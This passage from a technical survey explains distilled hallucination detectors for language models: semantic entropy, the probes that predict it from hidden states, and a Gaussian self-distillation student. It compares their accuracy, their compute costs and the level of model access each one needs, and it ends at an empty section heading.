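# Distilled detectors for language model hallucination and their dependence on white-box model access

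## How a distilled detector works and what access it needs

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of a passage from everything before it. Some of what it writes is fluent but wrong, which researchers call hallucination. Thorough methods of detecting hallucination ask the model the same question many times or search the web for each claim in an answer, which is too expensive for most operators to do for every reply. A distilled detector avoids most of this expense. Its builders run the thorough check once on a set of example answers, train a small classifier to predict the check's results, and then use the classifier alone.

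The best-known distilled detectors use internal values from the language model that only its operator can obtain. A customer who receives only finished text from a company's servers cannot run them.

### Two meanings of hallucination

The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. An answer may be false about the world, or it may lack support in a source the model was supposed to follow, such as a report it was summarising. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks define the term, calls the first a failure of factuality and the second a failure of faithfulness. An answer can fail either test and pass the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful because it contradicts the source.

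The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) instead defines one type of hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, so a false statement that agrees with that data counts as a factual error rather than a hallucination. This definition is hard to apply to commercial models because few people can inspect their training data.

The labels used to train a distilled detector determine what it learns to predict. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used web searches to label names, dates and citations, so their detectors learn to predict whether such details are factually false. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, had a second language model judge whether a passage supported each answer, so their detectors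 learn to predict whether an answer is faithful to the passage.

### Tokens, layers, hidden states and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, mixing in information from earlier tokens. By the middle of the stack, the vector for "bank" can encode that the sentence is about a river.

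A hidden state, or activation, is the vector that a layer produces for one token. Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion adjustable numbers called weights, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

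A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input. The commonest form is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one learned weight for each number in h, b is a learned constant, σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability of a hallucination. For Llama-2-7B, this probe has 4,097 learned numbers, so running it adds almost no computation to generating the answer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses the same formula without b as its baseline.

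### Early probes for truth

The idea that a model's internal computation carries usable information about its own errors is older than the current detectors. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) worked with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion weights. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and checked them against the answer key. Then they trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict from the question alone how likely it was to answer correctly, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". This was in effect distillation, because each label was based on 30 answers but the prediction took only a single pass through the model. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when they put the relevant Wikipedia article in front of the question. The same paper introduced P(True),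 a method that requires no new training. It uses the probability that a model assigns to "true" when asked whether an answer of its own is correct.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a detector without changing the model's weights, whereas training P(IK) meant adjusting all of them. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, fed each one to a model, and recorded the hidden state for the final token. They then trained a small neural network on these hidden states to separate true sentences from false ones on five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Using the best layer's hidden states, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, where guessing gives 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

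Most of those sentences came from tables of facts and followed fixed patterns, which makes the task easier than checking free text. The classifiers scored between 56% and 64% on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts how later work moved from small neural networks to simpler linear probes, which worked well enough to suggest that models represent truth along a direction in the space of hidden states.

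All these classifiers are trained on answers labelled as correct or incorrect, which requires an answer key or human checkers for every training example. A probe trained on such labels is an accuracy probe. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for these labels by measuring how much a model's answers disagree with one another.

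### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. If a model always answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, its answers have one meaning. If it answers "Naples", then "Rome", then "Berlin", they have three, and at least two must be wrong. Counting distinct strings would overstate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning.

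Farquhar and colleagues therefore sample N answers to the question and group them by meaning before counting. A language model takes two answers at a time and judges whether each entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. Two answers that entail each other go into the same cluster. The procedure compares each new answer with one member of each existing cluster and opens a new cluster if none matches. Ten answers require nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison takes up to two entailment checks.

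The two-way test is strict, so it can separate answers that agree but differ in detail. "BSkyB's digital service was launched on 1 October 1998" entails that the launch was in 1998, but not vice versa. In one of the paper's examples, the method split such answers into two clusters and wrongly reported uncertainty.

With the clusters in hand, the share of answers in each one serves as its probability p, and the semantic entropy is

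H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the clusters. Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With natural logarithms the three terms are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, and H is about 0.90 nats, the nat being the unit that natural logarithms give. Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, and ten with ten meanings would give log 10, or about 2.30.

The shares must be calculated by dividing by N, the number of answers. The formula in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) divides by K, the number of clusters, instead. This must be a mistake, because in the example it would give "probabilities" of 2, 1 and 0.33 and a negative entropy. Farquhar and colleagues divide by the number of samples, which they write as M.

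The discrete form counts answers, while a fuller form weights each answer by the probability the model gave to its tokens. The two forms performed about equally well in the original experiments.

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, and sampling several answers reveals this inconsistency. But a model that learned a common misconception from its training data will repeat it in every sample, so the entropy will be zero.

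### The recipe for distillation

Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer, because the model has to generate five to ten answers. To avoid this, they trained a probe to predict the entropy from a single answer. Distilled detectors generally work this way, with the compute-intensive measurement as the teacher signal and the small classifier as the student.

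1. Collect prompts. They took questions from four public question-answering datasets and did not need the answer keys to train the probe.
2. Generate an answer to each prompt with the model that the detector will watch, here by always choosing the likeliest token.
3. Compute the teacher signal. They sampled ten more answers per question at temperature 1, computed the semantic entropy and marked it as high or low.
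4. Store the features, here the hidden state at one layer and one token of the first answer.
5. Train the student to predict the mark from the stored hidden state.
6. Choose a threshold, the score above which the detector raises a warning, using examples kept out of the training.
7. Run the student alone. The model writes one answer, and the probe turns one hidden state into a score.

A distilled detector saves computation because step 3 is done only once. A team that labels 2,000 questions this way generates 20,000 extra answers. Computing semantic entropy directly would require another 20,000 for every 2,000 questions that users ask.

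Step 4 requires choosing a token and a layer. A hidden state from the last token of the question allows a warning before the model writes anything, while one from the end of the answer also reflects what the model wrote. The best layer varies, so builders try several. Azaria and Mitchell got their highest accuracy from the 20th of 32 layers in OPT-6.7b and the 16th in LLaMA2-7b, but for sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, the 28th layer did better than either. Storing every hidden state takes a lot of space. Salehmohamed and colleagues stored hidden states from all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B for up to 96 tokens, or about 25 megabytes per answer, compared with about eight kilobytes for one hidden state at the same precision.

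The threshold in step 6 can matter as much as the classifier, because a classifier can rank sentences well and still mislabel many of them if the cut-off is wrong. Azaria and Mitchell first used a threshold of 0.5 on sentences that OPT-6.7b wrote, and their 28th-layer classifier was right 64% of the time. They then used 30% of the sentences to find a better threshold, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%.

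Detectors differ most in where the teacher signal comes from. Some derive it from the model's own repeated samples, as in semantic entropy. This method uses no outside knowledge, so it cannot detect an error the model makes consistently.

The labels used to train a distilled detector can come from an outside judge or a web search. Salehmohamed and colleagues used the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct as their judge, and Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with web search. Both groups discard the judge after training, but its mistakes remain in the labels. A person who independently checked 50 of the web-search labels agreed with only 84% of them.

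The remaining source is the text returned by a closed model, one whose owner releases neither weights nor hidden states. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, query such a model several times per prompt, keep the answers that agree best with one another, and train a small proxy model, the student, to imitate them. To check a new answer, they pass it through the proxy and use the proxy's logits to estimate how uncertain the closed model was, which serves as the error score.

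### Access for training and access for use

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that retests 16 detectors under common conditions, sorts them by the access they require. Black-box detectors use only text, grey-box detectors also use token probabilities, and white-box detectors use the model's internals, such as hidden states. Commercial interfaces generally don't expose these internals. *OpenHalDet* classifies semantic entropy as grey-box, which fits the form weighted by token probabilities, but the discrete form requires only text.

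A single label of this kind covers three separate questions: what the builders need to train the detector, what the operator needs to run it, and whether the method only reads the model or also changes its weights. The methods described so far differ on these questions.

| Method | Needed to train | Needed to run | Effect on the model that writes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues | Weights, 30 samples per question, answer key | The retrained model | Changes all weights |
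| Truth classifier, Azaria and Mitchell | Hidden states, true and false sentences | Hidden states | None |
| Discrete semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues | No training | Text of several samples | None |
| Semantic entropy probe, Kossen and colleagues | Hidden states, ten samples per question | Hidden states from one pass | None |
| Probe with judge labels, Salehmohamed and colleagues | Hidden states, a judge model | Hidden states | None |
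| Linear entity probe, Obeso and colleagues | Hidden states, web-search labels | Hidden states | None |
| LoRA entity probe, Obeso and colleagues | Weights, web-search labels | The model with added matrices | Changes its computation |
| Proxy model, Cui and colleagues | Text of several samples per prompt | Text of one answer, and the proxy | None |

Distillation reduces the computation a detector needs at use, but not necessarily the level of access. The clearest example is the semantic entropy probe. Its teacher can work from text alone, so any customer willing to pay for ten answers can compute it. The student needs a tenth of the computation but requires hidden states, which that customer cannot get. The proxy model uses only text at both stages, although whoever runs it needs full access to the proxy itself.

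Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and adds small trainable matrices to them. Obeso and colleagues found that it improves detection, but the added matrices may also change the text the model writes, whereas a linear probe leaves the text unchanged. An operator who uses the LoRA version has to either recheck the model's ordinary behaviour or generate text with the original model and then run it through the altered copy, which adds a second pass over every answer.

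### How researchers score detectors

The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks outputs, so it requires no threshold, but an operator cannot use it to predict how many false alarms to expect.

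Recall at a fixed false positive rate comes closer to that. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags a chosen share of the correct statements, commonly 10%, and reports the share of hallucinations it catches. The LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, with a recall of 72% at a 10% false positive rate.

Suppose such a detector checks 1,000 statements, 900 correct and 100 hallucinated. It flags 90 of the correct statements and 72 of the hallucinations, so more than half of its 162 warnings are false alarms. If 500 of the statements were hallucinations, the same detector would flag 50 correct statements and 360 hallucinations, and most of its warnings would be right. The usefulness of a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 therefore depends on how often the model errs.

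The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On the same long answers, average next-token uncertainty and a long-form version of semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.71, but at a 10% false positive rate the first caught 30% of the invented entities and the second caught 39%.

Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, since benchmarks differ in what they count as an error, whether they judge whole answers or single phrases, and how their examples arose. For example, Farquhar and colleagues reported that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. When Li and colleagues retested semantic entropy on question answering with four newer models, it averaged between 0.59 and 0.66. Perplexity, which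 is computed from the log-probabilities of one answer and needs far less compute, scored between 0.67 and 0.76.

The retest used five samples instead of ten, and its question sets included multiple-choice and reading-comprehension tasks, whereas the original asked for free-form answers without a supporting passage. Either difference could explain part of the drop, and the published averages do not separate their effects. The lower figures are still a reason for caution about using semantic entropy as a teacher, because on some tasks the student learns from labels that are only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

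## Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues at the University of Oxford introduced the semantic entropy probe in June 2024. They suspected that a model's hidden states for a single answer already reflect how much the model's other answers would vary. If so, a linear classifier could estimate semantic entropy without sampling. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not match the question set's answer key, so their experiments measure factuality rather than faithfulness to a source.

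### Turning ten samples into one label

For each training question, the researchers stored the model's hidden states for one greedy answer, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. They also computed the semantic entropy H of ten more answers sampled at temperature 1. DeBERTa, a small language model, judged which of the ten meant the same thing when the answers were a few words long, and GPT-3.5 did so when they were full sentences.

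Kossen and colleagues converted this number into a label, high or low. They chose the threshold γ that minimises

E(γ) = Σ_low (H − m_low)² + Σ_high (H − m_high)²

where the first sum covers the questions with entropy below γ, the second covers the rest, and m_low and m_high are the mean entropies of the two groups. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61, 1.83 and 2.30. A threshold between 0.33 and 1.61 gives a total squared error of 0.32, while one between 1.61 and 1.83 gives 1.87. The rule therefore puts the threshold in the wide gap, where the data separate most naturally.

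The exact rule seems to matter little. Splitting the questions in half worked almost as well, and graded labels brought no improvement in early trials. For the long answers of Llama-2-70B, the group also dropped training questions with entropies between the 55% and 80% quantiles, which gave the probe clearer examples and helped slightly.

Finally, logistic regression fits the weights of a linear probe so that its output p approximates the probability of a high label. In the main comparisons, the probe's input came from five neighbouring layers, a total of 20,480 numbers for Llama-2-7B. The entropy probe did best with layers 28 to 32 of that model, whereas an accuracy probe did best with layers 18 to 22.

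The group used 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for long ones. A CPU can fit the regression, so nearly all the computation goes into generating the samples. The experiments took about 300 GPU hours in total.

### Reading the hidden state before or after the answer

Kossen and colleagues tried probing both the last token of the question and the last token of the answer. Probing the question's last token requires only a single pass through the model, so an operator can decline a risky question, or send it to a stronger system, before the model generates any text.

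Probes at the end of the question predicted entropy only slightly less well. This makes sense because the label, semantic entropy, describes the spread of answers to a question, not the quality of any one answer. When the model answers at a temperature above zero, these probes are limited because they give the same score to every answer the model might sample, including the correct ones.

### Results on question answering

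The experiments used four question sets: TriviaQA (general trivia), NQ Open (questions people typed into Google), SQuAD (questions written about Wikipedia passages, here without the passages) and BioASQ (biomedical questions). Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini gave short answers, averaging about 15 characters. Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B wrote full sentences of about 100 characters. Accuracy ranged from 21% for Mistral-7B on SQuAD to 89% for Llama-3-70B on TriviaQA.

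On short answers, the probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and later layers generally did better. On full sentences, the best scores came more often from the middle layers, probably because the last layers mostly prepare the next token, which in a longer sentence often has more to do with grammar than with the answer.

Predicting entropy is only useful if entropy indicates errors, so Kossen and colleagues also tested how well the same probes separated wrong answers from right ones, comparing them with accuracy probes trained on the same number of examples. The two kinds performed about equally when the test questions came from the same set as the training questions. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of accuracy probes to 2.8 points in favour of entropy probes, depending on the model. Each average covers only four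 question sets, and the standard errors run from 0.7 to 7.5 points, so differences this small don't show which kind is better. Equal performance is still a good result for entropy probes, because they can be trained without an answer key.

The entropy probes did better on unfamiliar question sets. The group trained each probe on one set, tested it on the other three and averaged the results. Entropy probes led by 10.5 points for Mistral-7B, 7.7 for Llama-2-7B and 6.2 for Llama-3-70B. The smallest lead was 2.2 points, for Llama-2-70B in one of its two answer formats. All four sets consist of factual questions, so this is a fairly mild test of generalisation. Later studies tested larger changes of task and language.

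Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lead. Uncertainty is a property of the model, so hidden states may encode it more directly than they encode agreement with an outside answer key. Accuracy probes may also learn shortcuts specific to one dataset, such as recognising a topic on which the model does badly. They found that hidden states predict entropy better than they predict correctness, which supports the first reason. This evidence is weaker than it looks because entropy can also be easy to predict for superficial reasons, as on BioASQ.

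### Yes-no questions and added context

For Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, the probes predicted entropy very well even from early layers, where the model has done little processing. The researchers attributed this to the dataset's many yes-no questions. Ten answers to such a question can have at most two meanings, so the entropy cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the entropy for an open question can reach 2.30. A probe can therefore score well on BioASQ just by recognising the form of the question.

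This shortcut would matter in use because a yes-no question would be grouped with the low-entropy ones even if the model answered it at random. Random guessing between two answers gives an entropy of 0.69, which is much closer to the low group's mean of 0.11 in the six-question example above than to the high group's 1.91. The entropy probes' lead over accuracy probes was also especially large on BioASQ, so part of their average advantage comes from the least typical of the four datasets.

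A second experiment provides better evidence that the probe tracks uncertainty. Each TriviaQA question comes with a passage that makes the answer easy to find. The group normally left these passages out. When they included them, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, which is equivalent to going from about six equally common meanings to fewer than two. The probe was trained without passages, yet its estimates of the probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell.

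The questions stayed the same, so a probe that had only learned which topics are difficult would not have reacted this way. An irrelevant passage of similar length would have been a useful control, since any added text changes the hidden states. The paper also doesn't explain why Llama-2-7B's baseline accuracy on TriviaQA is 26% in this experiment but 64.8% elsewhere in the paper.

### Tests in 2026

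The original probes did not perform as well as methods that sample ten answers, and a retest on newer models found the same gap. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) used four models with three to eight billion weights and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the question. The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the models. Its last column shows a simpler score, the average log-probability of the tokens in a single answer.

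| Question set | Semantic entropy from ten samples | Semantic entropy probe | Log-probability of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.646 |
| BioASQ | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.662 |
| MedicalQA | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

The probe scored four to nine points lower than the measurement it approximates. On the hardest set, MedicalQA, it did no better than log-probability, which requires neither training nor hidden states. An accuracy probe beat the semantic entropy probe on two of the sets and tied with it on BioASQ.

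The averages combine very different results for different models. For Gemma 3 4B, the probe came within half a point of sampled entropy on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but for Llama 3.2 3B it scored 16 points lower on TriviaQA. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so the scores for individual models are rough. Phillips and colleagues also trained on about 700 questions per set, and Kossen and colleagues expected more training data to narrow the gap.

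Computer code is a harder test because a single wrong token can break a program. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, adapted the method to three small models that write Python. They clustered programs by what they do when run, so differently written programs with the same behaviour counted as one meaning. Their probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear models, predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.89. The probes' scores were much less predictive of whether a program passed its tests, with correlations between −0.20 and −0.48. Average next-token entropy, which requires only the model's token probabilities, did about as well, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.42.

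Rakasi and colleagues then used the probe to decide when a model should rewrite its program, allowing up to five rewrites until the probe's score fell below a threshold. On 31 programming exercises, every model solved between one and three fewer with this method. On a harder set of 155 tasks, two models got worse and one improved. The probe flagged many programs that were already correct, and the randomly sampled replacements were often worse. The models and the first test set are small, but the result illustrates that a probe can predict its training label fairly well and still be a poor way to decide when a model should try again.

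### Errors the model repeats

Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss errors that the model makes consistently. In an example from *Semantic Energy* (2025), five samples repeat the same wrong answer and the entropy is 0, just as it would be for five correct answers. Such a question is labeled "low" in the probe's training data, so the regression learns to associate its hidden state with a low risk of hallucination.

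In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on correct answers mixed with either self-consistent or inconsistent errors. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

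A score below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, is likely here because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy by definition, while some correct answers come with a few stray samples and so look riskier. Accuracy probes that Tan and colleagues trained specifically on self-consistent errors scored 0.75 to 0.86 on new questions from the same set. Hidden states therefore contain some information about these errors, but a semantic entropy probe does not use it because its labels put the errors in the same class as confident correct answers.

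Sampling at a higher temperature exposes some of these errors, but not all. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, where models repeat the same answer more often than at 1.0, the temperature Kossen and colleagues used. *HACK* (2025) compared both settings and found hallucinations with low semantic entropy at 1.0, and more of them at 0.5.

The problem is much more common with some questions than others. On TruthfulQA, a question set built around popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes of hidden states. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the models nearly always gave consistent answers, whether they were right or wrong.

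Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The number stayed level or rose slightly with model size, while inconsistent errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, appears to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every problem eight times. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical. On 500 mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger. It rose in all ten combinations of model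 and question set.

The models also made fewer errors with reasoning. The smaller model gave two or more wrong answers on 25 of the mathematics problems with reasoning and on 117 without it. When Althoubi compared only the problems that the model got wrong in both modes, reasoning still made the wrong answers more alike. The study didn't compute semantic entropy, but a method that looks for disagreement will find less of it in the remaining errors.

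Agreement can also arise for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people independently ran the same multiple-choice science questions. With GPT-4.1, 28% of the distinct cases were confidently wrong for everyone who ran them. Shuffling the options on a smaller version of the model showed that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain answer positions.

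Operators can reduce errors only to a limited extent by setting a stricter threshold. Phillips and colleagues simulated a system that answers only when its risk score is low. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a system using entropy-based scores had to decline nearly every question to bring the error rate among those it answered down to 15%. Adding an accuracy probe helped. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.723 for the entropy probe alone to 0.836. The combination still takes only one pass through the model, but training it requires an answer key, which the entropy probe was meant to avoid.

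### When training pays for itself

Each training question costs 11 generations, one greedy answer and ten samples, so Q questions cost 11Q. Someone who computes semantic entropy directly also needs 11 generations for every user query, while someone with a probe needs only the answer itself and saves 10. The number of queries after which the probe has repaid its training is

N = 11Q / 10 = 1.1Q

With 2,000 training questions, the operator must first run 22,000 generations. The probe saves that many after 2,200 queries, which a service with 10,000 queries a day would reach in under six hours.

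This leaves out the comparisons of meaning, which barely change the answer. If they take as much compute as e generations per question, the formula becomes N = Q(11 + e)/(10 + e), which always lies between Q and 1.1Q. They also take little compute compared with the sampling. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reports running times for six models, in which the overhead of semantic entropy was only 2% to 8% higher than that of a sampling method without these comparisons.

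More efficient sampling would delay the break-even point. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimator of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer generations on average for the same performance. If that reduces ten samples to about six, a probe trained with the original procedure would need roughly 3,700 queries to save as many generations as its training used. An operator also has to train a new probe after replacing the model, because the old probe was trained on the old model's hidden states. The calculation counts only generations, so it ignores the probe's lower accuracy.

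Distilling semantic entropy into a probe reduces a check from eleven generations to one, but it requires white-box access instead of black-box access. A customer of a closed model can work out every high or low entropy label from text but has no hidden states to pair with the labels. The customer therefore has to keep paying for eleven generations per query, although sampled entropy is also the better detector on the average scores of Phillips and colleagues.

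## Distilling the whole distribution of answers

A semantic entropy probe gives each question a single score. An operator can use the score to see that the model's answers will vary, but not what those answers are, so it cannot help in judging any particular one. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a student to predict both where the answers fall in a space of meanings and how widely they spread. Phillips and his co-author Gustafsson also worked on the retest of semantic entropy probes on newer models.

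The student's only input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, taken before the model generates any text. Like the probe, it needs white-box access and adds little computation.

### From sampled answers to a density

For each training prompt, the group sampled 32 answers at temperature 1. An embedding model converted each answer into a vector z, so that answers with similar meanings got nearby vectors. The group then compressed each vector to 16 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

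The student is a small neural network. It takes the hidden state h and outputs a mixture of K Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds of probability in the embedding space:

q(z | h) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Cₖ)

Here πₖ is the weight of cloud k, μₖ is its centre and Cₖ is its covariance matrix, which sets its width in each direction. All three depend on h, and the weights add up to 1. If a model would answer "Naples" half the time and "Rome" the other half, a good student puts a cloud of weight 0.5 near each answer.

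Training adjusts the network to maximise

Σₓ (1/S) Σₛ log q(zₛ | h(x))

where x runs over the prompts and s over the S = 32 answers to each. This is maximum likelihood: the total rises when the student gives high density to the places where the sampled answers landed. No answer key enters the formula.

### Entropy without sampling

To turn the density into a risk score, Phillips and colleagues used the order-2 Rényi entropy,

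H₂ = −log ∫ q(z | h)² dz

The integral is large when the probability is concentrated in a small region, which lowers H₂, so a high H₂ means the answers are widely spread. For separate clusters, the equivalent entropy is the negative logarithm of the chance that two random answers fall in the same cluster. If three clusters hold 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the answers, that chance is 0.46 and the entropy is 0.78, compared with 0.90 for ordinary (Shannon) entropy.

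Shannon entropy has no general closed form for a mixture of Gaussians, so computing it would mean sampling or approximating. The order-2 version does have one, because the product of two Gaussians integrates to a third:

H₂ = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ πⱼ N(μᵢ; μⱼ, Cᵢ + Cⱼ)

Each term measures the overlap between two clouds. With ten clouds there are 100 terms, which is trivial next to running the language model.

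For a single one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1, the sum has one term, 1/√(4π) or about 0.282, so H₂ is about 1.27. Two such Gaussians with equal weights and distant centres barely overlap, so the sum halves and H₂ rises by log 2 to about 1.96. If their centres are only two units apart, H₂ is about 1.65, so two similar answers give less uncertainty than two unrelated ones. Semantic entropy does not depend on how similar the answers are once they are in different clusters.

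The width of each cloud also affects H₂. A single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an H₂ of about −1.04, so an H₂ of zero has no special meaning.

### What the training targets cost

The group trained each student on 4,000 prompts, which required 128,000 completions. A semantic entropy probe trained on 2,000 questions required 22,000. For an operator who would otherwise draw 32 samples per query, a student saves as many completions as its training required after 4,000 queries. At ten samples per query, this takes 12,800 queries. The students had 0.6 million to 10 million parameters and were attached to seven language models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters.

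Embedding 32 answers takes 32 passes through the embedding model, or 128,000 over the training set. In the worst case, every pair of answers must be checked for entailment in both directions, which takes 992 passes, or nearly four million over the training set. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), who introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that each comparison takes less time than generating a single token with a large model.

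Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, timed both approaches on 20 answers per question. Pairwise entailment took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, and a sentence embedder took 0.03 seconds. At those speeds, 4,000 prompts would take about 80 minutes with entailment and two minutes with the embedder. The proportional saving is large, but it is made only once and is modest compared with the computation needed to sample 128,000 answers. Phillips and colleagues also still used some entailment, because they chose the layer for the student to read by testing which one best predicted semantic entropy.

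### A weaker predictor of hallucinations

The comparison covered TriviaQA and an open-ended subset of MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many academic subjects. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, compared each answer with a reference answer, so the scores measure factuality. The table gives the mean AUROC over the seven language models. Teacher dispersion is the directly measured spread of the 32 embedded answers.

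| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU | Needed for each new question | Needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.804 | 0.663 | 32 samples, entailment checks | Nothing |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.759 | 0.628 | One hidden state | 32 samples per prompt, entailment checks |
| Accuracy probe | 0.771 | 0.679 | One hidden state | Answers marked right or wrong |
| Teacher dispersion | 0.699 | 0.647 | 32 samples, embeddings | Nothing |
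| Semantic Self-Distillation | 0.708 | 0.623 | One hidden state | 32 samples per prompt, embeddings |

The new method is the weakest of the three single-pass methods at predicting hallucinations. The semantic entropy probe beat it for all seven models on TriviaQA and for four on MMLU. The accuracy probe led by about six points on both datasets, and on MMLU it also beat sampled semantic entropy. One of the simpler probes is a better choice for anyone who only wants a risk score for each question.

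Much of the weakness comes from the teacher. Semantic entropy and teacher dispersion both start from sampled answers to the same questions, yet their scores differ by more than ten points on TriviaQA. Part of that gap comes from compressing to 16 dimensions. When teacher dispersion uses 128 dimensions instead, its score rises from 0.699 to 0.757.

Embeddings can also miss factual differences between answers. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, a general-purpose embedder still gave the two versions an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. Entailment models have the opposite fault, giving an average of 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed mainly in length. Which fault does more damage depends on the set-up. On TriviaQA with three other models, Hoche and colleagues measured 0.785 for an embedding method and 0.577 for semantic entropy.

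They then trained an embedder to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, with the question included in its input. Using this embedder raised semantic entropy's score on TriviaQA to 0.840. Such an embedder might make a better teacher for the Gaussian student, but training it requires answers labeled right or wrong, at least on some other set of questions.

A related experiment suggests that embedding distance is a poor proxy for error even when the right answer is known. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) trained probes that take the prompt's hidden states as input. Probes trained on the share of ten sampled answers that were wrong averaged 0.79 on SQuAD and 0.74 on Natural Questions. Probes trained on the average embedding distance between those answers and the reference scored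 0.55 and 0.58.

### How a student can beat its teacher

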